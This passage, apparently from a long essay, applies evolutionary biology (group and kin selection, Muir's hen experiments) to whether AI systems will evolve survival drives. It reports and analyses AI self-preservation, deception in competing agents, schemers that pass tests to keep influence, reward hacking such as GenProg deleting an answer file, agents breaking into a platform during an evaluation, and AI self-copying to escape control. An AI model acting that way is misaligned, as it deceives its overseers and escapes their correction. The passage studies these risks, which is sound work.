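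The Price equation could not have predicted any of these results without the assumptions about how many offspring each individual has. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replied that such an explanation is useful to someone who does not yet know the aim of the game, but he agreed that the equation defines selection and does not forecast its results.

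### Selecting whole cages of hens

William Muir, an animal breeder, tested selection between groups on egg-laying hens. Hens in shared cages often peck each other to death, so farmers commonly trim their beaks. Starting with a line of White Leghorns in 1982, Muir put the daughters of each male together in a cage of nine, without trimming their beaks. He selected or rejected each family as a whole based on its performance. For comparison, he kept an unselected line with one hen in each cage.

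Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports that annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days of the year, and the average number of eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Hens laid on 68% of the days they were alive, up from 52%, but most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Most of the improvement in survival occurred by the third generation.

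By the sixth generation, the selected hens died at about the same rate as unselected hens caged alone (9.1%), so sharing a cage was apparently no longer dangerous. Because the experiment did not include unselected hens in shared cages, better conditions in later years might explain part of the improvement, but probably not most of such a large and rapid change.

A more dramatic version of the experiment has become popular. Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with Muir by the biologist David Sloan Wilson, describes a parallel experiment in which Muir bred from the best layer in each cage. After several generations, only three of the nine hens in one cage survived, and they had plucked each other's feathers. Wilson explains that the best layers had been bullies, who laid more by suppressing the others. But Muir's 1996 report compares the hens bred by whole-cage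 selection only with the unselected line in single cages. It provides good evidence that selecting whole cages made the hens safer to live with, but did not test whether selecting individual birds would have made them more violent.

An experiment on Japanese quail tested this, and *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime in growing rabbits* summarises the results. Researchers restricted the birds' access to food and selected two lines for weight at six weeks. In the first line they considered only how a bird's genes affected its own weight, and in the second they also counted the effects on its cage-mates. After 23 rounds of selection, birds in the first line were no heavier, and deaths had increased by 0.32 per hatch. In the second line, weight had increased by 0.52 grams per hatch. The uncertainty in each figure is about half the figure, so the sizes of the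 effects are not well established. But the difference between the lines fits Muir's explanation that genes that helped a bird grow at its neighbours' expense produced no overall gain once those neighbours carried them too.

Whether aggression spreads can therefore depend on whether breeders select individual hens or whole cages. A hen that dies early lays few eggs, so her own survival matters under both methods. Only selection on whole cages also counts the eggs lost when one hen kills another. A forecast that hens will evolve to stay alive could be right under both methods without helping to predict whether they will attack each other.

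The success of group selection also depends on which animals share a cage. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups* lists the conditions under which it works best: small groups of close relatives, little movement between groups, and no survivors from failed groups joining new ones. These conditions seem rare in nature, but a breeder can impose them. Muir told Wilson that group selection does not work very well when groups form at random. Close relatives are not always necessary, though. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare and productivity in livestock* describes an experiment in which group selection changed the population size of randomly formed groups of flour beetles, while selection on individuals did not.

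Reduced aggression can be a disadvantage when animals live with others from outside their group. Muir recalls a pig-breeding company that used group selection and saw rapid improvements in the animals' welfare. New owners got rid of these pigs because the pigs could not stand up for themselves when farmers mixed them with other lines.

### The dispute over group selection

Until the 1960s, biologists often explained a trait by saying it was good for the group or the species, without asking how selection could have favoured it. Williams and John Maynard Smith persuaded most of them that this was usually a mistake. Selfish individuals would take over an altruistic group from within, and they normally reproduce much faster than groups replace each other. Many biologists then dismissed group selection and explained altruism by kin selection, in which genes spread through the help their carriers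 give to relatives.

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson set out to rehabilitate group selection, most fully in a 1998 book. They argued that selection between groups can outweigh selection within them, though it does not always do so, and that averaging over all the groups hides this process. In the worked example, the average altruist has 2.06 offspring and the average non-altruist 1.64, so someone who ignored the groups would think that altruism increases an individual's number of offspring. But in each group the altruists have fewer offspring than the non-altruists, and an altruist that stopped helping would have about 0.28 more offspring.

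Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner hold that kin selection already describes these facts, and the worked example supports them. On average, altruists live in groups that are 68% altruists, and non-altruists in groups that are 32% altruists. The difference, 0.36, is r, because r in Hamilton's rule measures genetic similarity, however it arises. With b = 2 and c = 0.3, rb − c is 0.42, which is the difference between 2.06 and 1.64. Multiplying this by the variance of the trait (0.25) and dividing by the average number of offspring (1.85) gives 0.057, the same change as before.

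Hamilton showed in 1975 that his theory could be restated in terms of groups, and Gardner concludes that the decades of argument were "largely over nothing". Muir's hens fit both descriptions. He selected between cages, which were groups. He also caged families together, so a hen that left her cage-mates alone benefited half-sisters who were likely to share the genes that made her peaceful.

The argument nevertheless resumed in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked Hamilton's theory in *Nature*. E. O. Wilson had been one of the main supporters of the theory as an explanation of sterile workers. *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (Woodford, 2019) reports that 137 biologists signed one of the critical replies. That many signatures is evidence of strong feeling among biologists, but it doesn't resolve the mathematical dispute.

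Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) modelled the evolution of insect workers and concluded that relatedness does not explain it. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, found that this kind of model assumed high relatedness throughout. When they allowed relatedness to fall, it mattered a great deal. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, replied that their critics had misrepresented the 2010 paper and studied hypothetical situations with no bearing on real insects.

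In *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* (2015), Queller, Rong and Liao interpret Nowak and Allen as defending a narrower claim, that when relatedness is high and constant, other factors determine which species evolve workers. They point out that this follows from Hamilton's rule, since if r doesn't vary, any differences must come from b and c. Queller and his colleagues have the better argument here, because a model that never varies relatedness can't be used to test whether it matters.

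### What is bookkeeping and what affects predictions

The number of offspring each individual has determines how much the share of altruists changes. Multilevel selection theory divides that change between groups and individuals, and kin selection theory divides it between altruists and their relatives, but the total is the same. In the worked example, altruists rise to 56% under both theories. Kramer and Meunier note that if the two theories are equivalent, evidence for one cannot be evidence against the other.

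The division can also be misleading about causes. Suppose fast hares happen to be concentrated in one of two valleys, and speed helps a hare equally whatever its neighbours are like. The valley with more fast hares will produce more young, so the between-group part of the Price equation is positive, although living in groups had no effect on fitness. Contextual analysis avoids this mistake by testing whether the group still affects an individual's fitness after allowing for the individual's own traits. But it can indicate group selection even when every group produces the same number of offspring.

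Hamilton's rule has a similar limitation. In its most general form, b is a statistical estimate of how an individual's fitness varies with its neighbours' traits, and c of how it varies with the individual's own trait. When biologists calculate b and c from results that have already occurred, the rule always gives the right direction of selection. To predict selection, they must estimate b and c in advance, and the rule can then fail. For example, if helping is useful only when several animals do it together, the benefit changes as helpers become more common, so a single measurement of b is not enough.

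In *Beyond formal equivalence*, Martins and Nomura (2026) review 94 studies and argue that mathematically equivalent models need not make the same predictions or give the same causal explanations. They also separate several questions that biologists combine when they ask what the "unit of selection" is: what competes, what gets copied, what has the adaptations and what benefits. For the t-haplotype, sperm compete and a block of DNA gets copied, while the mice that carry it are harmed. Asking what selection favours without specifying which of these is meant therefore gives no clear prediction about how a mouse will behave.

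Some disagreements do affect predictions. Burton Simon and colleagues argue that kin selection models cannot capture the long-term effects of groups splitting, merging and dying out at different times. If they are right, two models could give the same predictions for the next generation but different ones for the distant future. The usual equations do not resolve this objection, because they cover short periods and measure a group's success only by its members' offspring.

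Biologists also disagree about when selection makes a group behave like a single organism whose members serve its survival. Gardner and Alan Grafen have argued that this requires conflict within the group to be absent or completely suppressed, as in a group of clones. Supporters of multilevel selection often count a trait as a group adaptation even if it is a compromise between selection on groups and selection on individuals. The dispute is partly about words, but biologists can measure conflict within a group.

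Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, but other workers usually eat them. This policing leaves a worker little to gain by laying eggs, so she passes on her genes mainly by helping the colony reproduce. Biologists can therefore expect a honeybee colony to store food and defend its nest, and workers to die doing so. Where workers lay many eggs of their own, biologists should expect them to take fewer risks for the colony and to fight over who breeds.

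## Arguments that AI systems will evolve survival drives

A worker bee's behaviour depends partly on who controls her reproduction, and people still control the reproduction of AI systems. Developers decide which models to build on, and customers decide which to use. Anyone who predicts that AI will evolve drives for survival and resources has to explain why selection by people would favour these drives, or how people will lose control. One well-known prediction avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on selection.

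### Survival as a means to a goal

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. It would resist being turned off, because it could then win no more games. Boudry and Friederich quote his general conclusion that "AIs will have a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless someone explicitly builds them otherwise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument, usually called instrumental convergence, in *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument is that agents with very different goals will seek survival and resources because these help with almost any goal.

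The argument requires a system that pursues a goal across many situations, knows that people can switch it off, and can work out that being switched off would prevent it from reaching the goal. It does not matter how the system came to have the goal, which an engineer could have written. Gould and Lewontin objected to unsupported claims about what selection had favoured. Their critique does not apply here because this argument does not depend on such claims. It uses none of the four steps that lead from "it evolved" to "it will seek survival and resources".

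According to the instrumental convergence argument, self-preservation is a byproduct of being good at pursuing goals. This is closer to the explanation of antagonism in T cells, in which any cell with a certain ability will also have a certain side effect. The reasoning is looser than the mathematics of T cells, and the resulting drive would also differ from an evolved one. A system that values survival only as a means should let people replace it with a better system that has the same goal, whereas the evolved fear of death persists even in people who will never have children.

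Critics mostly deny that AI systems meet the conditions. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that chess computers have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But as Boudry and Friederich themselves say, a chess program contains no information that it is a program or that it has an off switch. Chess programs therefore can't be used to test an argument about systems that have this information.

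Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that the "goals" of software are narrow targets that depend on context, unlike the constant drives of animals, and that a language model will do nothing until someone asks it to. That describes a chatbot better than an agent that works on a task for hours. One reader replied by citing an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. They apparently sought access to do well on a task, which fits instrumental convergence better than an evolved drive for resources.

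Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that instrumental convergence cannot occur, because there are too many possible outcomes for any system to calculate the value of each. The same argument would seem to rule out instrumental goals in people, who can't calculate every outcome either but easily work out that dying would interrupt their plans.

### Reassurance from evolution

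Some writers use evolution to argue that AI will lack survival drives. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that human intelligence comes with a desire to dominate rivals and gather resources because it evolved through competition, and that intelligence itself implies no such desire. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he recalls the scepticism about AI doom that he expressed in the earlier book. Boudry and Friederich attribute a similar argument to the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

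Heylighen argues that organisms have survival drives because they must constantly rebuild themselves from food and energy, and die if the process stops. Selection has therefore given them internal substitutes for selection, such as a dislike of bitter tastes that makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. He concludes that a language model has no survival drive of its own, because it produces text for other people and doesn't have to maintain itself.

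This may well explain where human drives came from, but it doesn't show that drives can come only from selection for survival. Boudry writes that a desire for self-preservation must be either programmed directly or the result of thousands of generations of blind selection. These two options leave out byproducts. François and colleagues' first simulated networks evolved antagonism without any selection for it. An AI system could likewise acquire a disposition that nobody selected for or programmed, so a lack of selection for a trait doesn't show that the trait is absent.

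### Hendrycks's premises

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the most detailed version of the argument from selection. Its premises are:

1. Variation: there will be many AI agents, with different goals and abilities, because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to different uses.
2. Retention: each generation will resemble the one before, because developers copy, modify or imitate earlier systems. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data.
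3. Differential fitness: people will adopt, copy or imitate some agents more than others.
4. Strong competition: rivalry between companies and between countries will weaken safety measures and force people to hand over more decisions.
5. Selfishness: selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the things that limit selfishness in nature, such as kinship, will not make AI systems considerate of humans.

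He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of the future if those agents are also more intelligent than humans.

The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions, and Hendrycks is right that AI development meets them. But these conditions imply very little about drives. In an appendix, he lists ten things that meet them, including musical genres, legal systems and car designs, and nobody expects a car design to have a survival drive. Hendrycks notes that many of these things are not agents, but that means a prediction about drives must depend on what agents are like as well as on selection.

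Hendrycks also defines selfishness very broadly. A system is selfish if it tends to spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He counts an AI that takes over someone's job as selfish, even if it has no concept of a human. His conclusion could therefore be true even if no AI system had a drive to survive.

He does argue separately for self-preservation. If a company has two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so built into daily operations that switching it off would cause chaos, the company is more likely to keep the second. That is true, but a system can be hard to remove without having any disposition to avoid removal, as with an old payroll program that nobody knows how to replace.

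Being hard to remove doesn't guarantee success either, as Hendrycks's own history of web browsers shows. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, and some websites worked only with it, but people still switched to browsers such as Google Chrome. Microsoft now promotes Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks writes that an AI which doesn't preserve itself will "by definition" be less likely to spread. He qualifies this in his appendix, where he says that selfishness does not necessarily involve seeking power or self-preservation, because an agent might spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring or sacrificing itself for similar agents. He therefore prefers "fitness convergence", the idea that agents will come to have whatever traits get them copied, to instrumental convergence. He argues that an AI obsessed with making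 paperclips would lose out to rivals without that obsession.

Selection favours reproduction, so the right standard for judging a trait is whether it helps a model spread. This standard weakens the prediction that AI systems will evolve survival drives. If a model's files are stored on thousands of computers, switching off one running copy barely affects how widely the model spreads. Customers might prefer a model that is easy to switch off, in which case that trait would help it spread.

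Hendrycks's main evidence that competition overrides safety is the history of AI. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to deep learning, which performs much better but is far harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they selected for opacity, let alone for self-preservation. In Sober's terms, the selection of opacity was a by-product of selection for performance.

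Hendrycks therefore supports only part of the inference with evidence. He shows that AI systems undergo selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, and gives some reason to think that competition makes this selection strong. He gives plausible reasons why a disposition to avoid shutdown might help a system spread, but no evidence that it has done so. He mostly assumes that development will produce such dispositions in forms that selection can act on. In his appendix, he follows Godfrey-Smith in requiring that a trait vary, that it help cause wider copying, and that developers retain the variation without bias. Anyone predicting self-preservation would have to check that it meets these conditions.

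### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that processes that meet them can differ enormously. They use the idea of a "Darwinian space" from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book on Darwinian populations. The space has a dimension for each feature that makes selection more or less like the standard case. These features include how accurately individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in a trait, and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics instead of luck. Finches would be close to the corner that represents the standard case. Most computer viruses are further away, because they copy themselves but do not mutate.

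Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with the standard case in several ways:

| | Standard case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from rivals and older systems |
| Selection | Blind | By people with some foresight |

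The first three differences affect how well selection can build up complex traits over many generations. For instance, if developers freely borrow one another's ideas, a useful feature can spread without the rest of the system it first appeared in. Boudry and Friederich consider the last difference the most important because it affects which traits selection favours, as when people breed dogs for obedience.

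Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this definition, all commercial AI systems were domesticated at the time of their paper. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, because an army could breed them to kill. They claim only that selection by people will not produce selfishness by default.

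Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. He argues that people who face strong competition choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices amount to natural selection. On this view, so does nearly all industrial AI development. But competition favours different things in different markets. Boudry and Friederich point out that commercial aviation became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. For example, the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed poor security and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

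Boudry and Friederich admit that AI can go wrong in many more ways than aviation can, and that engineers understand aeroplanes much better than they understand AI models. They reply that breeders domesticated animals and plants without knowing about genes. But they mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, which shows that controlling reproduction doesn't prevent unwanted side effects.

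Software provides clearer examples of people controlling reproduction and still getting something they did not want. *The artificial life lesson* (adaptivesoftware) describes GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolving them. When researchers tested whether a program's output was in order, GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list. When they compared the output with a file of correct answers, it produced a program that deleted the file. These programs did what the tests rewarded, though, and showed no sign of a survival drive.

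Boudry and Friederich's examples are good evidence that not all selection works like selection in the wild. Whether AI will resemble obedient dogs or GenProg's programs depends on whether people can measure what they want to select for.

### Breeding a system that can deceive

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a selfish AI could work out what its developers are selecting for and pretend to be docile so that they would keep it. They agree that such a system would try to subvert its own domestication, but reply that the objection is nearly circular because it assumes that the system is already selfish. For selection to produce that selfishness, systems would have to become gradually more selfish and deceptive over many generations, without developers ever managing to select against these traits.

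Selection will make deceptive AI systems common only if they are copied more often than docile ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 candidate systems, 900 are docile, 90 openly resist control and 10 hide their resistance. If developers discard the 90, the deceptive systems' share rises from 1% to 1.1%, but it will not grow further if they are copied no more often than the docile ones. If deception also makes a system look more useful, so that it leaves 5% more copies per generation than a docile system, the deceptive share will reach about 11% after 50 generations and 59% after 100.

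Hendrycks suggests that such an advantage could arise because people tend to adopt systems that appear useful. If they reward a model for answers they believe are true, they may teach it to tell them what they want to hear. He also expects AI systems that design their successors to go through many generations very quickly. But at the rate companies now release models, 100 generations would take a long time, and developers could improve their tests in the meantime.

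The circularity objection counts against the claim that selection creates selfishness, but a system could still acquire an unwanted goal in some other way, for example as a byproduct of training, and then hide it. Boudry and Friederich accept that this could lead to catastrophe but classify it as a different kind of risk, which is correct if the question is what selection will produce.

### Evolution without a breeder

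Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point. If AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human control, blind selection may take over and favour systems that seek resources and resist people who try to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich add that even then, a sufficiently intelligent system might avoid blind selection by planning its own development.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, argued in PNAS on 20 April 2026 that "evolvable AI" may arrive soon. In their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control weakens. They argue that in ecosystems even very simple replicators reliably evolve to cheat, exploit and deceive.

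Proponents cite experiments on digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual world in which programs compete for memory and processing time. Copying introduces errors, and nobody decides which programs should succeed. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, shorter programs that copied themselves faster evolved first. Parasites, which could reproduce only by using other programs, evolved next. Some hosts became immune, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* adds that cooperative programs appeared later and that cheats then invaded them.

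Later platforms have produced similar results. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes webs of competition, predation, parasitism and mutualism that grew from one or two ancestral programs.

These results are good evidence that selection can produce exploitation in software without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence for survival drives. The first programs to succeed in Tierra did so by copying themselves faster, and the parasites by losing the ability to copy themselves unaided. Ray also made Tierra's copying process unreliable, which supplied plenty of variation. Ordinary computers copy files almost perfectly, and selection can't act on a million identical copies of a language model. Escaped AI systems could evolve only if something introduced heritable differences, such as agents rewriting their own instructions or retraining their copies.

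Attempts to stop such systems could themselves favour traits that help the systems survive. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, imperfect control selects most strongly for ways to escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose each sweep of the internet deletes 99.9% of ordinary copies but only 99% of a rare type that hides better. Each sweep then makes the rare type ten times as common relative to the ordinary type. If the rare type starts at one copy per million ordinary ones, and both types multiply equally between sweeps, they will be equally common after six sweeps.

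The case for expecting something like a survival drive is strongest where deletion is the main thing that prevents an AI system from leaving copies. Selection would then directly favour avoiding deletion. However, a system might avoid deletion by hiding, copying itself faster or being too small to notice, and only some of these would require a disposition to seek survival.

### The argument in PNAS

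Müller and his co-authors also criticised the comparison with domestic animals. As HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises it, breeders selected animals for traits that did not affect people's ability to control their reproduction, whereas developers will select AI systems for intelligence, which may help them escape control. However, people bred dogs for obedience, which affects control a great deal. The worry about intelligence is still reasonable. If more intelligent systems tend to be harder to control, selection for intelligence will make AI systems less controllable as a correlated response, unless people also select strongly enough for control.

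Boudry responded with a short commentary in PNAS and a longer version titled *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He again cited chess computers to argue that intelligence need not make a system harder to control. They show that a system that only plays chess can become more intelligent without becoming harder to control, but the link between the two may be stronger in agents that write code and use the internet.

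He also disputed how close current research is to an ecosystem. His opponents cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a language model rewrites coding agents and then tests the new versions. Boudry replied that success on coding tests largely determines which agents reproduce, and that people chose those tests. This makes it a breeder scenario, though its breeders could run into the same problem as GenProg's.

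Researchers also disagree about AI models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than husbandry, because users may select for popularity or the ability to avoid filters even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders also produced the many kinds of dog, and that breeders with different aims make it less likely that all AI will become selfish. He seems right about the general trend, but a single group could still release a system that copies itself.

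In *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can easily miss rare catastrophic failures. A system that can deceive people could gain power over them and use it to obtain the ability to replicate. They also pointed out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Given the stakes, they wanted regulators to act before the danger is certain.

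GPT-4 did not reproduce in the wild, but the evidence of self-copying makes that less reassuring. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to self-copy did not evolve, and say only that it could allow an ecosystem to begin. Continued evolution would also require heritable variation and enough time outside human control.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that breeders have always judged animals by their behaviour and appearance. He also argued that language models do not really deceive. A moth's misleading wing markings affect how many copies of its genes survive, he argued, but nothing about a language model's future spread depends on whether it deceives anyone. That claim about language models is too strong. If customers prefer a model that misleads them about its abilities, its developer may build on that model and abandon others, and training also reinforces some behaviours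 over others. Müller and colleagues' argument requires only that deception help a system escape, even if the deception did not evolve.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he thinks someone will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose. He expects security experts to contain the damage, as they have with computer viruses, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He acknowledges that human hunters are an exception, since they helped wipe out many large animals. A feral AI that competed with people for electricity and computers might need people no more than those hunters needed any one species of prey.

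In another PNAS letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for a practical way to tell the two scenarios apart. They propose that regulators use measurable thresholds to assess how readily an AI system could evolve. Without some such measure, people can describe the same system as a breeder scenario or as the beginning of an ecosystem.

### Agents that revise their own instructions

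In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when language-model agents compete and then rewrite their own strategies. They created 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's contract. Each agent had a private description of its true abilities, costs and schedule. The client, another language model, saw only what the bidders said. An auditing model compared the bidders' statements with the private descriptions and counted the false ones.

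The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max-Preview. After a bidding session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions, though its underlying model stayed the same. The researchers gave some agents no guidance on how to improve and encouraged others to be honest or to deceive.

The table gives the range across the six models when their original instructions did not mention deception.

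| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contests won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Share of turns containing deception | 36–64% | 48–78% |

All six models won more often and deceived in a larger share of their turns after revising their instructions. Ying and colleagues also tried strategies from one scenario in nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won every contest with strategies developed when deception was encouraged, while Qwen won only 67% with a strategy developed when honesty was encouraged.

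Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerged as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Their experiment could not show this, because each agent revised its instructions only once and no population of agents passed its instructions to offspring over many generations. The agents were also highly deceptive from the start, so competition at most increased an existing tendency. GPT-4o served as both client and auditor. The researchers found that its judgements agreed well with those of human reviewers, but bidders might learn to persuade GPT-4o in ways that would not work on other clients.

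Gemini won every contest after revising its instructions with encouragement to be honest, although about 40% of its turns still contained some deception. The title's claim that "deception wins" is therefore too simple, since deception was not the only way to win.

The experiment is more useful as evidence about variation than about selection. When these models revise a strategy to win, they readily produce more deceptive versions, which selection could favour if deceptive agents also left more copies. The experiment provides little evidence about survival drives, since no agent could do anything to avoid deletion. A direct test would involve copying the instructions of successful agents with small changes for many generations, then checking whether agents had begun to resist deletion even when this did not help them win contracts. The test should also vary who chooses the winners, since Muir's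 results with hens depended on selecting whole cages.

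## Selected traits and byproducts in trained AI models

Selection can also act inside a single model. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, which is called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Nothing has offspring, but as in natural selection, some tendencies become more common because of their effects. It may therefore seem reasonable to infer that a model rewarded for finishing tasks wants to finish tasks, wants reward, or wants to stay switched on so that it can finish more tasks and get more reward.

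### Several motives for the same behaviour

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) turn this reasoning into an explicit method in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat a model's decisions as the combined effect of many "cognitive patterns", or computations that influence its behaviour. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. To predict which patterns will persist, a researcher works out what each would do in training and whether those actions would help it keep its influence until people use the model.

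Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for getting a good rating from a second model. Three kinds of motive could all earn the maximum:

- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer has some long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and earns reward so that it will still have influence once developers release it.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives, such as passing whatever tests are present and pleasing the rater, which together produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

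The motive developers intend often does slightly worse than these motives. If some tests are faulty, a model motivated only to write correct code will score lower than one also motivated to pass the faulty tests.

These motives produce the same behaviour in training but can lead to very different behaviour later. A schemer would look for chances to gain power, while a kludge might just go on writing code. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows that developers will then try to remove this tendency before releasing it. Like a salmon that dies after spawning, it has been selected for a disposition that ends its own influence. A model that wanted lasting influence would refuse. Even a reliable prediction that training produces reward-seekers would therefore not imply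 that it produces survival drives.

Training favours all three motives, so reward alone doesn't determine which one a model ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris compare training to updating a prior probability on new evidence. If the odds of a kludge, a reward-seeker and a schemer are 90 to 9 to 1 before training, and all three earn the same reward, the odds are the same afterwards. Nobody knows the real odds, and the arguments about them conflict. A great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which favours schemers. Reward-seekers can skip working out why reward is useful, which favours them. Narrow habits are quicker still, which favours kludges.

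Training can also strengthen only behavior the model produces. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without learning certain ways to cheat that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. A tendency that is already common gets more chances to earn reward, so a small early lead can grow. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A model's starting tendencies thus limit what training can produce, much as development limits what natural selection can produce.

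Developers add another round of selection when they test a model and retrain it if they dislike the results. This can remove reward-seekers that accept harmful offers, but it can also favour schemers that are good enough at passing tests.

One reader objected that the behavioural selection model omits reflection, which may be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AI systems. People sometimes change their desires by thinking about them, and an AI system might too. Mallen has since agreed that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. He also said that culture, rather than selection on our ancestors, explains much of human motivation, and that he expects something similar in AI systems once they can share memories and work coherently for long periods. These are large concessions for a predictive model, but it remains useful for listing the motives that a given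 kind of training would reward, and for showing that good behaviour in training is weak evidence about which of those motives an AI system has.

### When reward-seeking should spread

A model can earn high reward without any concept of reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every training task. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, uses a toy model to examine when training should still favour reasoning about reward. It sorts a model's attempts into those that involve such reasoning and those that rely on task-specific skills. Whichever kind succeeds more often becomes more common. Both kinds improve with practice, and either can eventually reach a perfect score.

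Simple arithmetic, like that of the finch equation, illustrates this. Suppose a model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts, and that these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training multiplies each kind's frequency by its success rate, the odds of reward-seeking rise by a factor of 1.2 per round. If the task-specific skills catch up after ten rounds, reward-seeking loses its advantage and levels off at about 6% of attempts.

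If the model trains on several kinds of task at once, the habit of reasoning about reward carries over between tasks, so each round strengthens it as much as three rounds would without the carryover. Task-specific skills don't carry over and still need ten rounds to catch up. Reward-seeking then reaches about 71%.

The toy model's main result is that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over. The relationship is roughly a power law, so each tenfold cut in the starting rate multiplies the required variety by about the same factor. Making reward-seeking rare before training would help, but it could still take over if the training were varied enough.

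This result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward helps on average and that it carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. Commenters pointed out that the toy model includes no penalty for such reasoning, and that arithmetic also carries over well but is not a form of reward-seeking. The post warns against taking the details too seriously and proposes experiments on small models to measure each quantity.

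Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations have since developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework that they use to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They present it in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers tested it on real language models, and they hope people can use measurements to settle arguments about what training favours, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

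### Measuring what a model is after

In one well-known experiment, a game-playing agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right, which looked identical to seeking the coin as long as the coin stayed there. Such results are common enough that Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how goals carry over in agents from more than 100 sequences of training tasks, using over 250 unfamiliar environments.

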